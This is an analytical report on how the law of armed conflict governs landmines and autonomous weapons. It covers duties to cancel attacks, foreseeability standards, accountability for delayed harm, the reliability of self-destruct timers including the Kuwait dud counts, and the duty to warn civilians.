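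Delay affects both parts of this assessment. The risk to civilians may rise as families return to their villages, and the military advantage may fall, because the value of destroying a tank depends on what it is doing and how the war is going. Schmitt and Thurnher note that a tank firing on friendly troops is worth more as a target than one far from the front, and that a headquarters is worth less once its army is close to defeat. They would like commanders to be able to adjust an autonomous weapon's limit on acceptable civilian harm to suit the situation. With an ordinary mine, the commander can only decide whether to lay it.

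### Who can cancel or suspend?

The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet in advance. Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the article's planning duties, this duty does not specify who must act, so it seems to bind anyone with the power to stop the attack, including an officer who took over the sector after the engineers left.

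But something can become apparent only to a person who is paying attention, and states disagree about whether the duty requires anyone to do so. According to SIPRI, some read it as indirectly requiring people to supervise an autonomous weapon and keep the ability to stop it. The sources for this reading include Venezuela and a joint commentary by nine states, among them Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico. These states also rely on the duty to take constant care, which applies throughout a military operation, not just during its planning.

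Other states reply that the law requires only what is feasible. They argue that requiring every attacker to be able to stop a weapon after launch would outlaw missiles that nobody can recall, which armies have long used. They also doubt that a human supervisor adds much when fighting moves at machine speed.

Both points are fair for a missile that flies for a few minutes, because little news can reach the crew in that time and they could hardly act on it. But a mine that stays active for three weeks leaves plenty of time for news to arrive, and the fighting near it may move very slowly. An officer who learns that a bus service has resumed can no longer argue that the weapon acts too fast for a person to intervene. If the army still holds the ground, it can remove the mine or close the road, and either step would suspend the attack in practice.

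The case is different if the enemy has since taken the road. The officer may know about the buses but be unable to reach the mine. Calling off the attack is then not feasible, so the law does not require it. However, when the mine was laid, the commander could probably foresee that the army might lose the road. The loss of control was part of the plan, or at least one of its obvious risks, so the commander had to take it into account in the original decision.

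The ICRC concludes that neither instructions given before an attack nor a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism is enough by itself to satisfy the duty to take precautions. It still wants such mechanisms in weapons that nobody can switch off, which raises the question of how far a timer can replace a person who can cancel the attack.

### The ICRC's test of every possible strike

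The ICRC wants the user to judge every possible strike in advance, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This test is stricter than it may sound when applied to each of the main rules.

The rule of distinction requires that whatever sets off the weapon be a military objective at the moment of the strike. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A tank normally meets the first condition wherever it goes. A civilian lorry that the enemy borrows to carry soldiers meets it only during that use, and no weight sensor can detect the change. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

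That restriction would not be enough for a pressure mine, because any vehicle heavy enough can set it off. The ICRC would call it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or did not know what else might. The commander must either have good grounds to think that no civilian vehicle heavy enough to trigger the mine will use the road while it is active, or keep such vehicles away.

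To assess proportionality, the commander must decide which strikes may be counted together. Several states assess military advantage over an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form part of one concerted operation, such as loitering munitions sent against several radars to break an air-defence system, but insists that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Two mines that destroy two tanks in the same column would count as part of one attack. An explosion under a lone vehicle a month later would have to be justified separately, without counting the advantage gained from stopping the column.

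The test requires the commander to consider only what is foreseeable. If an earthquake closes the main highway and diverts traffic onto a mined track, the commander may not have broken the law. The return of displaced families, harvest traffic, a ceasefire and the loss of the road to the enemy are far easier to foresee. The longer the weapon stays active, the more such changes the commander has to consider, and the harder it is to be confident that every strike would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that users can pass the test only under strict limits on duration, area, targets and number of strikes, and it would allow autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent.

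### What a reasonable commander could know

Schmitt and Thurnher apply a different standard to the same decision. They argue that the law should not require perfection from machines, since it has never required it from soldiers. A court should ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have made the same decision.

For them, the decisive moment comes when the commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander has to understand what the weapon can do and what limits its designers built into it, and then judge whether it will perform lawfully in that place. Whether the judgement was reasonable depends partly on how accurately the weapon's sensors can assess its surroundings, how quickly those surroundings change and how much doubt there is about who is present. The law tolerates some doubt, and more in heavy fighting than in a quiet area.

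This standard also becomes harder to meet with time. Schmitt and Thurnher state that the longer ago a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and generally the less reasonable the decision to use it. They mention weapons whose settings depend on a study of daily life in the target area, because that life may change before the weapon strikes. Their argument is about sophisticated systems, but it applies more strongly to a mine, because its designer fixed the trigger years before anyone studied the road.

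SIPRI found that the dominant view among states in the GGE on LAWS tied the permissible delay between the legal assessment and the use of force to the surroundings. People could make the assessment further ahead in a static or controlled place without civilians, but had to make it closer to the use of force if the place was populated or changing quickly. No state had set out a detailed position on how long a delay was too long.

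Both approaches judge the commander on what was knowable beforehand, and both treat a long active period as a problem. They differ on risks that the commander has noticed and thinks are small. Under the ICRC's test, if a strike on a civilian bus is possible and reasonably foreseeable, the commander must prevent it or not lay the mine. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, the commander may be able to accept that risk if the military reason is strong enough.

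The ICRC's version has the advantage that an army cannot easily justify laying a minefield by giving low estimates of civilian traffic. But if "possible" includes very remote events, almost no weapon could pass, since even a rifle bullet may hit someone behind a wall. The test remains usable mainly because of the qualification about foreseeability, and the paper gives no figure or rule for how likely an event must be to count. In practice, a commander who applied the ICRC's test would still have to judge reasonably which possibilities to ignore.

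### The rules on placing mines

Amended Protocol II turns some of these general duties into rules about the act of placement. It applies to anti-vehicle mines as well as anti-personnel ones, and to civil wars as well as wars between states. It prohibits any placement of a mine that:

- is not on, or directed against, a military objective;
- uses a method of delivery that cannot be directed at a specific military objective; or
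- may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, as under the general rule of proportionality.

In a town or village, an army may not treat several clearly separate military objectives as one. For example, it may not scatter mines across a whole town just because there is a barracks at one end and a fuel depot at the other.

The first of these rules concerns where the mine is placed, and a piece of ground can satisfy it if the ground is a military objective. According to the ICRC, objects such as a hill or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. The first rule may therefore allow a mine on the road to such a bridge, even though a school bus could set it off. The protection of the bus depends on the third rule and on the duty to take precautions.

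The third rule also bears on the dispute over small risks. If the "attack" is the placement of the whole minefield, a bus that sets off a mine is incidental harm, and the commander can weigh that risk against the value of stopping the column. If each explosion is its own attack, the attack on the bus brings no military advantage to weigh against the harm. The treaty's wording fits the first reading better because it prohibits placement only when the expected civilian harm is excessive, which implies that an army may sometimes lay mines while expecting some civilian harm. But this isn't conclusive, since the drafters may have been thinking of a civilian car next to a tank when the tank hits a mine.

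The treaty also requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and defines these as precautions that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. It lists four circumstances that the commander has to consider, without excluding others:

1. the short- and long-term effect of the mines on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists;
2. possible protective measures, such as fences, signs, warnings and monitoring;
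3. whether alternatives to mines are available and feasible;
4. the short- and long-term military need for the minefield.

The first and fourth of these require the commander to consider what happens after the battle. A commander who needs the field for two days but lays mines that can affect civilians for years will struggle to justify that choice if shorter-lived mines or another weapon were available. The list does not specify how much weight each circumstance carries, so two careful commanders could reach different decisions about the same road.

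### Mining the approach to a bridge

A commander has orders to delay an armoured column at a river bridge. Scouts estimate a 70 per cent chance that the column will reach the bridge within two days and a 15 per cent chance that it will arrive on day three. Otherwise it will come later or cross elsewhere. The commander also learns that refugees in cars and farm lorries are leaving a town to the north, and that there is a 30 per cent chance they will reach the same bridge on day three. Real commanders seldom have figures this precise, but using them here makes the choices easier to compare.

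The commander must first decide where to lay the mines. Both the column and the refugees would use the main road. If there is a forest track that the column has to take but the refugees do not, and mines there would delay the column about as well, the commander should choose the track. Here the scouts report that the column is coming by the main road, so mines on the track would not delay it.

On the main approach, the commander has good grounds to call the bridge a military objective while the enemy is about to cross it. If the column turns away, those grounds disappear but the mines remain. The commander should also ask whether a missile crew on the near bank could do the job. If the crew would have to hold an exposed position against the whole column, the law probably does not require the commander to use the crew instead of mines.

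The number of mines involves a similar trade-off. A denser field is more likely to stop the column, but the column may halt after losing its first vehicles, leaving most of the mines in place. Refugees who arrive later would face greater danger, and one explosion would not clear the way for those behind. The commander therefore needs a military reason for the additional mines, not just for having a minefield.

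How long the mines stay active is the most important choice. Suppose the available mines become inoperable after either two or three days. The third day adds 15 percentage points to the chance of catching the column, but it also brings a 30 per cent chance that refugees will drive onto the field. If the first lorry carries ten people and an explosion would kill most of them, the expected number of civilian deaths from the extra day is high. Schmitt and Thurnher endorse a military manual's warning that excessiveness is not a matter of comparing the numbers of civilian and enemy dead, so these figures cannot settle whether the third day is lawful. But the commander has to justify that day separately, because most of the military benefit comes in the first two.

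Under the ICRC's test, the commander has to limit the minefield to two days or arrange to keep the refugees off the approach, because a strike on their lorry is foreseeable and would be unlawful. The reasonableness standard leads to the same answer on these facts, since a 15 per cent chance of delaying the column hardly justifies a known 30 per cent risk to a crowd of refugees. If the risk were 2 per cent and the bridge were the last obstacle before a besieged city, the two standards might well give different answers.

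Suppose the commander chooses two days, and at noon on the second day a scout reports that the refugees left early and will arrive by evening. It is now apparent that the attack may hit them. Soldiers still at the bridge can stop the lorries, and engineers can open a lane. But if everyone has withdrawn across the river under fire, nobody can do either, and the mines will still be active when the refugees arrive.

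The commander was wrong to think only about day three, because people who flee do not keep to a timetable and an early arrival was also foreseeable. Schmitt and Thurnher advise commanders who send a weapon into an area where communications are jammed to recognise that the launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgement. A commander who plans to withdraw from a minefield is in the same position, and should either leave behind people who can respond or count the refugees as a risk from the first hour.

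### Who answers for a truck weeks later?

In another version of this case, the mines have no time limit and the column crosses elsewhere. The army withdraws, and five weeks later a farmer's truck sets off one of the mines, killing the farmer.

The ICRC does not examine the problem of accountability in its paper, though it insists that people remain accountable for the legal judgements behind an attack. A prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person knew and intended, probably when the mine was laid. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach, and so a war crime, if the attacker acts wilfully and knows the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and if death or serious injury results. For the crime of attacking civilians, the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, as quoted by Case Matrix Network, required an intentional attack by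 someone who knew, or could not possibly have been unaware, that civilians were the target. Amended Protocol II requires states to punish people who break its rules and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians.

These standards would cover a commander who mined the road to cut off a village's food. They might cover one who had watched buses cross the bridge every day and laid the mines regardless. They are a poor fit for one who expected the column, meant to clear the mines afterwards and never thought about farm traffic. That commander may have failed to take feasible precautions, but Article 85 does not list careless verification among the grave breaches. Lawyers also disagree about how far "wilfully" covers a person who saw a serious risk and took it, which is a likely state of mind behind a badly chosen minefield.

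The delay is a further difficulty because the tribunal's definition also requires deaths or serious injuries. Whatever the commander intended, the crime would not have been complete for five weeks. The statute of the International Criminal Court may set a different rule for attacks on aid workers and peacekeepers. The legal scholar Knut Dörmann, also quoted by Case Matrix Network, writes that launching the attack would be enough even if the weapon failed and missed its target. If laying a mine is an attack, a commander who deliberately mined an aid convoy's route could commit that crime before the convoy set out.

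The engineers may have to answer as well as the commander. They cannot rely on their orders if these were manifestly unlawful, as Schmitt and Thurnher point out about attacks generally. An order to mine the only road out of a refugee camp might be manifestly unlawful. An order to mine a bridge approach before a battle normally would not be, even if an engineer noticed tractor tracks and had doubts.

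A superior can also be responsible for failing to act. Article 86 covers superiors who knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who did not take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. The rule was written for command over people, and a mine is not a subordinate. If the engineers laid the field lawfully, an officer who takes over the sector, hears about the farm traffic and does nothing has no subordinate's breach to answer for. The officer may still have broken the duty to cancel or suspend the attack, but only if it is still going on five weeks later. The timing of the attack could therefore decide whether the officer has violated the rules on attacks at all.

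A state can be responsible for a violation even if no one person is proven to have had a guilty mind. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. If several officers each made a small mistake about the bridge, a criminal court might acquit all of them, but the state could still have broken the law through their combined conduct.

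Amended Protocol II also makes each party responsible for all the mines it has used, and requires it to clear, remove, destroy or maintain them. After active hostilities end, whoever controls the area must start this work without delay. In the example, that may be the enemy, in which case the army that laid the mines must provide technical and material help, as far as the enemy permits. These duties apply even if every mine was lawfully placed.

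The farmer's family may still receive nothing. If the commander took all feasible precautions, and final clearance is not yet due because the fighting continues, the death may involve neither a crime nor a violation by the state. The treaty makes a party "responsible for all mines", but it attaches that phrase to the duty to deal with the mines themselves and contains no separate duty to compensate the people they injure. A lawyer for the family could still argue that this responsibility includes paying for the harm the mines do.

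## Can a built-in time limit replace the power to call off an attack?

The farmer who died five weeks after the battle would have lived if the mines had stopped working after two days. Some mines do stop by themselves, and the United States now allows its forces to use only this kind. Unlike a person's power to cancel, a time limit still works when the army has lost the road and nobody can get back to the mine. But it doesn't protect anyone until it takes effect, or at all if the mechanism fails.

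### Three ways for a mine to expire

Amended Protocol II defines three mechanisms that can end a mine's active period without human help.

**Self-destruction** means that an automatic mechanism, built into the mine or attached to it, destroys the mine. If it works, only fragments remain. However, the mine normally explodes, which may injure anyone nearby, as experts pointed out in the ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001). The mine may also explode earlier than its setting suggests. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, quotes an army manual stating that American scatterable mines self-destruct after 80 to 100 per cent of their set time. A mine set for 15 days may therefore explode at any time in the last three days.

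**Self-neutralisation** means that a built-in automatic mechanism makes the mine inoperable without destroying it, so the mine stays in place with its explosive inside. An army that still holds the ground can collect such mines and use them again, which the experts at the ICRC's meeting considered economical. But a neutralised mine may look just like a live one to villagers. The experts worried that people would either stay off land that was now safe or, having seen many mines that did nothing, become careless around live ones. They suggested a flag or other outward sign to show that a mine had neutralised itself, and a design that would leave the mine inert after any malfunction.

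**Self-deactivation** happens when a mine irreversibly runs out of something it needs to work, such as battery power. This also leaves the mine and its explosive on the ground. Nobody sets the exact moment, because temperature and other conditions can greatly change how long a battery lasts. Under the treaty, self-deactivation is a back-up for the other two mechanisms.

### One hour in 1907

The law first required built-in limits for naval mines. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the crew stopped controlling them. Anchored mines had no time limit, but had to become harmless once they broke loose.

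Under this rule, the hour starts when a person loses control of the mine, not when the crew lays it, so the limit applies once nobody can intervene. It is strictest for drifting mines, whose position nobody can predict. The treaty set no time limit for anchored mines, where the crew at least knows where the explosion will happen. A landmine is more like an anchored mine in that its location is known but the time of the explosion is not.

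The one-hour rule is hard to judge by its results. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty and later state practice, finds that the treaty has never been strictly applicable in any war, but concludes that it influenced the customary law on sea mines.

### The figures agreed in 1996

The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II sets numerical standards for anti-personnel mines that an army delivers remotely. If an army scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them activate, the standards work out like this:

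1. Within 30 days, no more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct, so up to 100 mines may remain.
2. After 120 days, the self-destruction mechanism and the back-up together must have left no more than one in 1,000 functioning as a mine, so one may remain.

The back-up therefore has to stop at least 99 of the 100 mines whose first mechanism failed. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail no more than 1 per cent of the time, since 1 per cent of 10 per cent is one in 1,000. The treaty sets only the combined result, not this 1 per cent figure, so a manufacturer with a more reliable timer could meet it with a less reliable back-up.

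The calculation is wrong if mines with failed timers are also more likely to have failed back-ups. Suppose that 10 of the 100 remaining mines have a defect that disables both mechanisms but leaves the mine able to fire. The back-up also fails in about one of the other 90, so about 11 mines stay dangerous instead of one. A test of the timers alone would not reveal the problem, because 10 per cent of them failed, which the treaty allows. Even a perfect back-up in the other 90 mines would leave the 10 with the shared defect.

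A shared part can also help. If one battery powers both the timer and the sensor, a battery that dies early stops the timer but also disables the mine. To know whether timers and back-ups fail independently, somebody has to examine mines whose timers have failed and check the state of their back-ups.

A mine type that meets the standard may still leave more danger behind than the figure of one in 1,000 suggests. The standard covers the mines' design and manufacture, but an army may use them in conditions the designers never tested. It also counts only activated mines that still "function as a mine", so an object that no longer reacts to a vehicle but explodes when a child picks it up may not count. GAO describes a US test in which an anti-vehicle mine did not explode when triggered but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it.

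### The weaker rule for anti-vehicle mines

None of these figures applies to anti-vehicle mines. Article 6 of Amended Protocol II requires remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature, but only "to the extent feasible". It specifies no failure rate or number of days.

The treaty does not require such a mechanism for anti-vehicle mines that engineers lay by hand. As far as this rule is concerned, most of the mines in this report's examples, which engineers lay on a road before a column arrives, could therefore stay active for decades. The treaty is stricter about hand-laid anti-personnel mines, which generally have to meet the 30-day and 120-day figures unless the army marks, fences and monitors the area and clears it before leaving.

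Article 6 does set one requirement more demanding than a number, which is that the back-up must be designed so that the mine stops functioning when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed in position". A timer can only be set by guessing when that will be. If the enemy column surrenders on the first evening, the mine no longer serves its purpose, but a timer set for two weeks still has 13 days to run.

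Armies could often set a fairly short time limit. The experts at the ICRC's 2001 meeting observed a strong trend in military doctrine towards active periods of four to six days for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, and saw no real military need for 30 days. Current American policy allows a longer period but covers more mines than the treaty does. The Department of War (2025), formerly the Department of Defense, issued interim rules in December 2025 while it reviewed its landmine policy. These require every mine, whether scattered or laid by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a self-deactivating back-up. According to the policy, mines that do so reliably, within a period suited to the threat, "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks".

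### What the tests found

American officials have claimed much better reliability than the 1996 standards require. The Department of Defense told GAO that 99.99 per cent of its self-destructing mines destroyed themselves as intended and that the back-up worked more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Its mine programme office reported that none of the almost 67,000 mines tested at a proving ground over 14 years remained live.

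When a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence), which here means 45 in a million. The proving-ground tests therefore support the claim of 99.99 per cent, at least for mines in similar condition to those tested that land on similar ground.

In 2020 the Department of Defense gave an even lower figure, a "6 in 1 million chance" that a US mine would still be active after its set period. A Pentagon official quoted by Task & Purpose, a military news site, gave the same failure rate for Gator, a system that scatters anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines together from aircraft. Tests of 67,000 mines could not establish a rate that low on their own, so the figure presumably also relies on other data or on an assumption that the timer and the back-up fail independently.

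Other official documents give higher failure rates. The army manual quoted by GAO warned soldiers that 2 to 5 per cent of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. An army study from July 2000 put the dud rate for one artillery-delivered anti-vehicle mine at over 7 per cent with a short timer and over 10 per cent with a long one. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed.

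Some of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "failure". Of the 66 Volcano mines, GAO identifies only one as a hazardous dud, meaning that it could still explode. Another 24 had never armed, six exploded early and one exploded late. Counting only hazardous duds gives a failure rate of about 0.2 per cent for this test, while counting every mine that did not work as planned gives almost 12 per cent. A soldier crossing the area afterwards cannot tell by looking whether a dud is hazardous. Under the manual, soldiers are to treat any mine found after its self-destruct time as unexploded ordnance.

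### The mines left in Kuwait

The 1991 Gulf War provided a much larger, unplanned trial. American forces reported using 117,634 mines, all with self-destruct timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. After the war, the government of Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors and hired contractors to clear them. An American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, worked in one sector and reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not destroyed themselves. GAO calculated that, at the official failure rate of one in 10,000, there should have been about 12 in the entire war zone.

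GAO's figures for each type of mine show how uneven the evidence is:

| Type of mine | Used in the whole war | Duds reported in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator anti-vehicle | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| Artillery-delivered anti-vehicle | 432 | 746 |
| Artillery-delivered anti-personnel | 432 | 185 |

The third row cannot be right, since a contractor cannot find 746 duds if the artillery fired only 432 mines. The Department of Defense cited this discrepancy in its reply to GAO, arguing that the company had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of different systems. It called the data unreliable and objected that GAO was mixing up mines with other unexploded munitions. It also said there was no evidence that American mines had caused any American casualties. GAO agreed that military records attributed none to them, but found that the records for 142 casualties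 were too vague to rule this out.

The discrepancy is a good reason not to use the total of 1,977 to calculate a failure rate. But excluding both types of artillery mine still leaves far more duds than the official rate predicts. The company reported 1,046 Gator duds, compared with about 12 predicted from all the Gator mines dropped in the war. Of the reported Gator duds, 205 were anti-vehicle mines, compared with nine predicted.

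Another possible explanation GAO heard was that American forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported. This could explain the artillery figures but not the Gator figures. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, aircraft would have had to drop over 10 million Gator mines to leave 1,046 duds, and American forces took only 2.2 million mines of all types to the Gulf. Either the company misidentified a large number of objects, or the mines failed far more often in the desert than in the tests.

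There is some reason to trust the company. About 150 of its staff were retired American military specialists in explosive ordnance disposal. The Pentagon's own manager for mine programmes visited the site, saw unexploded American ordnance there and judged the company's recording thorough and accurate. A Pentagon study of clean-up costs used the same data. The Pentagon gave GAO no alternative count.

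If the Gator figures are roughly right, at least 0.2 per cent of the anti-vehicle mines and 3 per cent of the anti-personnel mines did not self-destruct. These are minimum figures because they come from a single sector, and American aircraft also dropped Gator mines elsewhere in Kuwait and in Iraq. Both rates would be well within the 10 per cent that the 1996 treaty later allowed for the first stage, but they contradict the official claim that self-destructing mines leave no hazardous mines behind.

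The count in Kuwait provides little evidence about the second stage. Clearance was still going on in late 1992, long after every battery should have died, and nobody seems to have measured how many of the mines would still have reacted to a vehicle. Former staff of the company told GAO they had treated the duds as hazardous. They also believed they had seen some Gator duds explode more than a year after the war without anyone touching them, and suspected that heat was the cause.

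Heat can undermine the 1996 calculation because it acts on every part of a mine, and on all the mines in an area, at the same time. GAO found similar warnings about sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces in military manuals. Between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. Many mines that fail for such reasons never arm and so may be fairly harmless, but the failures will tend to cluster. A failure rate averaged over many test sites may therefore be much too low for a particular hillside. GAO also noted that all American mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so different models could have similar faults.

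Some American officers seem to have doubted the technology as well. Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran and former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had said to him privately that they would never use scatterable mines in their own area of operations, even with short timers, because they would not trust the timers with their soldiers' lives. The officers were presumably more worried about mines in their own path than about statistics. Civilians who return to a road have the same worry and usually know less about the mines.

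### Reports since 2022

More recent reports confirm that such mines remain a practical problem but do not give a failure rate. Landmine Monitor's *United States*, a country profile by researchers who track mine use worldwide, records that deminers in at least 28 countries have cleared American anti-personnel mines, including some with self-destruct and self-deactivation features. To calculate a rate, one would also need to know how many of these mines armies had laid and how many had expired properly. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, but that total does not show how many were victims of mines with timers.

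Gator mines were apparently used in combat in March 2026 for the first time since 1991. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines* (2026) reports that weapons experts identified BLU-91/B mines, the anti-vehicle type in the Gator system, in images from a village near Shiraz in southern Iran. CBS could not independently verify the images, and the American military command for the region declined to comment. In the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), a database of weapons identified from photographs, specialists concluded from a square adaptor on one of the mines that an air-delivered cluster bomb had released it.

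Iranian state television reported that the devices had killed several people and that some had exploded after people handled them. A visitor named Lascaris, accompanied by Iranian government representatives, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he saw four mines in the village and that witnesses showed him where a 31-year-old father had died. Common Dreams, an American news site, described the death of a man who picked up a mine that had landed near his car. These accounts come partly from one side in a war, and some may describe the same death.

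Without the date of the drop and the timer settings, nobody can tell whether any of these mines had failed to self-destruct on time, and all of them may have been working as designed. The War Zone, a defence news site, notes that such mines can be dangerous to move even though they have no known anti-handling device. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned on CBS that other vehicles could set them off, and that they might explode spontaneously, hours or days after landing, next to somebody who did not know they were there. A working timer causes these spontaneous explosions, and making it more reliable would not remove the other dangers either.

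### The argument that a timer is a humanitarian gain

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE on LAWS, makes the most developed official case for timers. It lists five ways autonomous functions could protect civilians, starting with self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the same talks, proposes that the group catalogue such examples and again lists these mechanisms first.

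The 2018 paper argues from existing practice. Both Hague Convention VIII and Amended Protocol II recognise that a mine should become harmless once it has served its purpose. Anti-aircraft guns often fire shells that destroy themselves in the air, so that misses do less damage on the ground. The paper suggests applying more sophisticated versions of these mechanisms to a wide range of weapons, and concludes that states should encourage such technology instead of stigmatising it.

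Once an anti-aircraft shell has missed, nobody has any reason to want it to explode on the ground, and no later news could change that. The gunner therefore loses nothing by leaving the matter to a fuse. A mine's timer, by contrast, has to mark the point when the commander stops wanting explosions, and it has to be fixed before anyone knows how events will turn out.

The paper also cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its engagement in the time its commander and operator intended must either stop or seek further input from an operator. An ordinary mine with a timer can only stop. Seeking input would require a communications link, which raises separate problems.

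Still, a timer protects civilians better than almost any instruction to soldiers could. It does not depend on an army's discipline, records or willingness to return, and it works equally well if that army loses the battle. If 2 per cent of the timers fail in a minefield of 1,000, deminers have 20 mines to find instead of 1,000. Other things being equal, a timed mine is preferable to a permanent one.

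One could argue from what the United States says in the paper that a timer makes the power to cancel unnecessary, though the United States does not argue this itself. Commanders need to be able to cancel an attack because circumstances change. Fewer changes occur in a short period than in a long one, so a short enough period would leave almost no reason to cancel. This argument is sound within limits that depend on how busy the road is.

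### How short would the period have to be?

In this example, a single mine lies on a farm track that a civilian vehicle uses at random times, once every ten days on average. If the timer works, the chance that a civilian vehicle reaches the mine within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). The table below uses the three American settings and the 30-day maximum. The right-hand column assumes that 5 per cent of timers fail (the top of the army manual's range) and that a mine with a failed timer stays active until its battery dies about 120 days after laying.

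| Timer setting | Chance of a civilian vehicle if every timer works | If 5 per cent of timers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2% | 7% |
| 48 hours | 18% | 22% |
| 15 days | 78% | 79% |
| 30 days | 95% | 95% |

Real traffic is less regular than this, and not every mine that fails to self-destruct can still fire, so the right-hand column probably exaggerates the effect of failures. But the pattern does not depend much on the exact numbers. Most of the danger comes from mines that fail to expire when the timer is set to 4 hours, while almost all of it comes from mines that work as designed when the timer is set to 15 days. The failure rate, long disputed at between 0.01 and 5 per cent, therefore matters for clearance and for very short settings, but it hardly affects the risk to a farmer who uses the track during a two-week active period.

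A person who can intervene reduces the risk differently, by keeping vehicles away from the mine. If guards near the track stopped nine out of ten civilian vehicles, the risk over 15 days would fall from 78 to 14 per cent, slightly below the risk from an unguarded mine with a perfect 48-hour timer. A short timer can therefore reduce the overall risk about as much as a fairly good guard.

The guard and the timer protect different people, however. The guard can spare a family because somebody saw their car, while the timer protects only people who arrive after the second day. If a school that had closed because of the fighting reopens the next morning, a bus full of children may reach the mine 16 hours after the engineers laid it, with 32 hours left on the timer. The mine will still be armed, even if the driver, the school and the commander all know by then that the bus is coming.

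A timer lets the commander control how long the mines stay active and, if the mechanism is reliable, how many remain afterwards. It doesn't affect what sets off a mine or who uses the road before the time runs out, and it can't end the danger early if the reason for the mine disappears. The commander must address these limits by other means, mainly through the choice of road and the strength of the evidence about who uses it.

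### Shorter timers and more minefields

If 48 hours is too long for a busy road, the army can sometimes use a 4-hour mine instead, for example when the column is already in sight. But a commander who needs to block the road for a month would have to keep laying new 4-hour mines.

This would bring back human judgement in one respect, because each time the mines expired, somebody would have to decide again whether the road still needed blocking, and could take the reopened school into account. Commanders might well decline to order a new minefield even if they would never have bothered to cancel the existing one.

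Laying new minefields more often leaves more mines active past their time limit, because some timers fail in every field. If 2 per cent fail, a single field of 1,000 mines with a 30-day timer leaves about 20 unexpired mines. Fifteen successive fields with 48-hour timers would cover the same month and leave about 300. If the back-up takes 120 days, each of those could stay active for 60 times as long as the commander intended. More frequent decisions would therefore leave deminers with more work, and more civilians might die after the fighting than were saved during it. The engineers would also have to return to the road every two days, or scatter the mines from a distance with less precision.

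### Timers as a reason to relax other limits

A timer may also change how an army uses its mines. In 2020 the Department of Defense dropped an earlier policy's distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, saying that safety features in all its operational mines made it unnecessary. The Department of War's 2025 interim policy sets no express geographical limits on mines with timers and back-ups. It leaves limits on their use to rules of engagement and requires precautions to protect civilians, including advance warning where circumstances permit.

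If commanders respond to timers by mining places they would otherwise have left alone, such as roads through villages, some of the benefit is lost. American forces have used mines so rarely since 1991 that there is little evidence on whether commanders do this. But a timer is a weak reason to relax limits on mining roads with civilian traffic, because it reduces long-term danger, whereas those limits also protect people on the first day.

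The same distinction applies to the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Before laying the mines, a commander who expects to lose contact with the road can count a short timer as one reason to think the risk to civilians is low. But if an officer hears about the school bus at hour 12, and soldiers could still stop it, the fact that the mine will expire the next day does not excuse failing to send them.

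## What do warnings, markings and records add?

The driver of the school bus could also turn back if somebody had told them about the mine. A warning changes what civilians do but doesn't change the weapon. Timers and careful placement can protect people who know nothing about the mine, whereas a warning protects only those who receive, understand and believe it and have another way to go. A warning also puts a human decision much closer to the explosion, because a driver who sees a sign has to choose whether to go on. But the driver has no control over the mine and usually knows far less about it than the army that laid it.

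### The duties for mines on land

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) uses nearly the same words, with the same exception, in two rules that cover anti-vehicle mines. Article 3 requires effective advance warning of "any emplacement" of mines that may affect the civilian population, and Article 6 requires it for any delivery or dropping of scattered mines.

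The mine rules apply when an army emplaces a mine, whereas Article 57 applies to attacks. Lawyers who disagree about whether laying a mine is an attack can still agree that it is an emplacement, so an army cannot escape the mine rules' duty to warn by arguing that the attack comes later.

Neither treaty explains what makes a warning effective or which circumstances excuse not giving one. Warnings are meant to let civilians avoid the danger, so civilians presumably need to receive them in time to act and learn roughly where the mines are. For example, a driver who learns from a leaflet only that there are mines somewhere in the province cannot tell which roads to avoid.

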